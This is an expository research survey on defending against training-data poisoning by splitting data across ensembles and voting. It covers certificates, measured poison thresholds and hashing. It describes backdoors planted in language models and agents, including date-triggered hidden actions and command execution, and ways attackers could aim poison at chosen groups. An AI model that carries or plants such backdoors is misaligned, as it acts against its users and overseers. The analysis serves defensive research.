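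On tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, LeFCert had a clean accuracy of 98% and certified 96% of images against three poisoned examples. Deep Partition Aggregation scored 88% and 60%. These percentages come from only 50 test images, but a test with 500 gave LeFCert 99% and 96%. Much of LeFCert's advantage comes from its use of class names, since the same kind of classifier without them scored 88% and 72% on the 50 images. The methods whose guarantees cover any change to an example certified no images against five poisoned examples, which is half of the examples in one class. Two variants of LeFCert whose guarantees cover only tiny changes to each poisoned image certified 6% and 24%.

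LeFCert is a single classifier that uses all 50 examples, and it limits each one's influence by discarding extreme distances instead of dividing the data. But pretraining also makes division much cheaper. The partition vote certified 60% of images with 6% of the examples poisoned, presumably using the same pretrained features. When Levine and Feizi trained 50 models from scratch on CIFAR-10, they could certify half of the images against only nine insertions or deletions, or 0.018% of the data. (Five classes are easier to tell apart than ten, so not all of the difference comes from pretraining.)

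Language models can benefit similarly, because fine-tuning a pretrained model takes far less text than training one from scratch. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* reports validity certificates, which rule out particular harmful outputs, for more than 90% of cases in one setting. The certificates hold against nine poisoned samples and cover more than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of generated text.

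If the defender divides only the fine-tuning data, however, the certificate does not cover the pretraining text, where Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues planted their backdoors. Lai and colleagues likewise allow the attacker to change only the 50 examples, so the defender has to trust all of CLIP's pretraining data. The estimate for LAION-400M suggests that image-and-caption collections from the web are cheap to poison.

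Poison in a shared pretrained model can defeat the vote completely. If the model represents every image with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, fifty classifiers built on it could all label a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, even if each learned from clean examples. The vote would be unanimous, so the wrong label would receive the largest possible certificate.

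## How many poisoned samples it takes to turn one model

When the models in an ensemble share no poisoned features, an attacker has to turn each one separately. The ordinary vote certificate assumes that one poisoned sample is enough to turn each one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated a larger number for label flips, and in experiments with real backdoors it also usually takes more than one sample. The number in those cases ranges from a few dozen images to tens of thousands of documents.

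Let q be the number of poisoned samples needed to turn one model. A hash function spreads samples roughly evenly over the m groups, so each model receives about 1/m of the poisoned samples. The attacker therefore has to plant about q × m samples to give every model q of them. Turning just over half of the models would be enough, but with an even spread, the number of poisoned samples per model approaches q in all of them at about the same time. Splitting the data among ten models therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many poisoned samples.

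This assumes that q stays the same when the training set shrinks. Suppose instead that a model learns a backdoor whenever 0.1% of its training data is poisoned. If the attacker poisons 0.1% of the whole dataset, about 0.1% of each group is also poisoned, and every model learns the backdoor. Wang and Feizi point out that splitting the data then gains nothing.

### Black patches on ImageNet photographs

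Wang and Feizi tested this on the same ImageNet ensembles whose accuracy fell steeply as the number of groups grew. They picked training images at random, put a black square in the centre of each and changed its label to class 0, the first of the 1,000 classes. The square was either 16 by 16 pixels, a sixteenth of the image, or a single pixel. To measure the attack's success rate, they put the square on every validation image and counted how often the ensemble predicted class 0. The table gives the success rates for one model trained on all the data and for votes over four and 16 models.

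| Poisoned images | Share of the data | 16×16 patch, 1 model | 16×16 patch, 4 models | 16×16 patch, 16 models | One pixel, 1 model | One pixel, 4 models | One pixel, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0025% | 70.3% | 56.9% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 0.005% | 85.2% | 78.3% | 56.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 0.01% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 0.03% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
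| 1,281 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 66.9% | 2.1% |

A vote over 16 models can certify robustness to at most eight poisoned images, but this one almost completely resisted the one-pixel trigger when the attacker had poisoned 3,843.

Each group contains about the same share of poison as the whole dataset, but splitting the data still weakens the attack. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, the one-pixel attack succeeded 81% of the time against a single model and 2% of the time against 16. Wang and Feizi use the term *poisoning overfitting* for this drop in the attack's success rate when the training set shrinks and the poisoned share stays the same. Their explanation is that a network that sees only a few poisoned images can memorise them one by one without learning the general rule that the black pixel means class 0, so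 the pixel has no effect on a new image.

The one-pixel results are close to what a constant q would produce. Spreading 1,281 poisoned images over three models, or 3,843 over nine, gives each model about 427. The success rates were similar, at 15% and 17%, even though the poisoned share was three times as high in the second case.

Splitting the data helped much less against the larger patch. With 16 models, an attack using 128 poisoned images succeeded about as often as one using 64 against a single model, so the sixteenfold split only doubled the number of poisoned images the attacker needed. Even with 32 poisoned images, an average of two per model, the attack succeeded 22.5% of the time.

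The voting rule may be partly responsible. These models were inaccurate and were choosing among 1,000 classes, so the clean votes were scattered and class 0 could win with only a few. Ties also go to the lowest-numbered class, which was the attacker's target. This probably explains why the ensembles chose class 0 slightly more often than the single model did when the one-pixel attack was too small to work.

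### A near-constant count in language models

The strongest evidence for a constant q comes from Souly and colleagues, who needed about 250 poisoned documents at every model size they tested. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text.

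The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in every model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when many appeared in the same batch, perhaps because training updates the weights only once per batch.

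The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Under the formula they fitted to these results, a hundred times as much data raises q by only about five.

This means that a model trained on a small part of the data is hardly easier to backdoor than one trained on all of it.

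### Other backdoors need other counts

Later experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they give very different values for how many are needed. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to perform a hidden action once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately over 161 training runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even in datasets that were nearly half poison, and it became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so an attacker who gives each model in an ensemble barely enough poison might turn some but not others.

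Other backdoors need far fewer poisoned samples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and 90 poisoned samples gave an average success rate of 91%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that it takes fewer poisoned examples to backdoor a larger base model than a smaller one from the same family. If that holds more widely, an ensemble of small models would be somewhat harder to backdoor than a single large model.

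The backdoor of Hu and colleagues is at the other extreme. It has to survive several stages of clean training before an agent runs the attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, it had no effect at any model size. With 50,000 and a rare string as the trigger, it worked on 21% of prompts in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but on less than 1% in both a smaller and a larger model. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

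Clean data can also make a fixed amount of poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white corner patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network labelled 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

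Their explanation is that without the clean images, the network can learn to predict the label 7 from the shapes of the digits. The clean images show that only the patch changes the label. Splitting by hash preserves this contrast, because each group keeps roughly the same mix of clean and poisoned data. But in a similar experiment with a language model, Clarke and colleagues found that the backdoor still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added. Splitting can leave each model with fewer poisoned examples than that minimum.

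Poison that only makes a model worse in general behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage to a language model's predictions on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. Each group has the same poisoned share as the full dataset, so splitting the data should not reduce the damage to each group's model.

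### What this implies for ten language models

Souly and colleagues did not test ensembles, so the following estimate is an inference from their results. Suppose a developer divides 260 billion tokens into ten groups and trains a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. The model size and the amount of text per model are both within the range that Souly and colleagues tested.

If an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents, each of the ten models now trains on about 25 of them, far fewer than the 100 that failed to turn a model in the experiments. Turning the models takes between 100 and 250 documents each, or 1,000 to 2,500 in total. The certificate for ten models covers at most five poisoned documents, so the ensemble would probably withstand hundreds of times as much of this kind of poison as the certificate can guarantee.

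The attack still takes little effort in absolute terms. At the average length in the experiments, 2,500 documents make up 0.0016% of the text, and someone who can publish 250 web pages can probably publish 2,500. The number of documents the attacker needs grows only in proportion to the number of models, while each model's share of the data shrinks by the same factor. Raising that number to between 10,000 and 25,000 would take 100 models, each trained on 1% of the text.

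Voting might defend better against a backdoor that produces gibberish than this estimate suggests. Turned models would produce different random words, so their votes would be split, and a few clean models that agreed on the next word could still win. If the backdoor has a fixed output, such as a particular command, the turned models' votes would not be split in this way.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* compares a single language model with an ensemble under an attack that poisons 10% of the human preference data to insert a chosen name into a model's answers. For "Starbucks", the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against one model and 1.6% against a vote over 20, although about 10% of each model's data was presumably still poisoned. The individual models may not have resisted the poison. If each of them inserted the name in a quarter of its answers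 but at different points, a majority would rarely choose it at any one point.

### Aiming poison through the hash

The estimate of q × m depends on the poison spreading evenly across the groups. An attacker who knows the hash function can send poisoned samples to particular groups. When Levine and Feizi's plain pixel sum is used to assign images to ten groups, making one pixel three levels brighter moves an image from group 4 to group 7.

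If all ten models answer correctly and q is 250, the attacker can win the vote by putting 250 poisoned samples in each of six groups. That takes 1,500 samples, compared with 2,500 for all ten groups. Choosing which groups to poison saves more samples when the vote is already divided. If the attacker's target answer has three votes and the right answer has seven, turning three models is enough, which takes 750 samples.

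The certificate of Levine and Feizi already allows for this, so aiming reduces only the additional resistance seen in experiments.

Wang and Feizi reply that it is wrong to assume attackers can easily choose a group. Their hash multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a random weight wᵢ and takes the remainder after division by a large prime p:

h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ (mod p).

Here n is the number of pixel values, and p is the first prime above 2⁴⁸. If the weights are secret, the attacker cannot predict how much changing a pixel will shift the result. Wang and Feizi also show that two different images have the same hash value with probability at most 1/p. They use two independent sets of weights, so the chance that any two of the 1.28 million ImageNet images match on both hashes is about 10⁻¹⁷.

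Keeping the hash weights secret stops an attacker from aiming poisoned samples at a chosen group. An attacker who could calculate the hash would vary each sample slightly until it landed in that group, which takes about ten attempts with ten groups. The defender can prevent this by drawing the weights after collecting the data.

An attacker can concentrate poison in two other ways even when the hash is secret. Exact copies of a sample all have the same hash value, so 250 copies of one document would land in the same group. Levine and Feizi define the training data as a set, in which copies count only once, and a defender who relies on an even spread should likewise remove duplicates. If the defender instead groups data by user, the data from a single hostile user may easily exceed q.

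### Why a measured q is not a guarantee

q depends heavily on which backdoor the attacker chooses. Against a single ImageNet model, the one-pixel trigger needed 1,281 poisoned images for a success rate of about 70%, while the 16×16 patch needed 32. A defender who tested only the one-pixel trigger would overestimate q by a factor of 40.

Both patches were simple, and Wang and Feizi placed them on randomly chosen images without trying to defeat the ensemble. They suggest that attackers could design poison that avoids poisoning overfitting, so that a model learns the trigger from very few examples. Splitting the data would then improve robustness much less.

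The defender's training method also affects q. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90. A defender could lower the learning rate to make each model harder to turn, though this might also reduce accuracy on the intended task.

A defender cannot use a measured value of q in a certificate, however large that value is. A certificate requires a number of poisoned samples below which no attack can work, but experiments can only find the smallest number that worked among the attacks tried.
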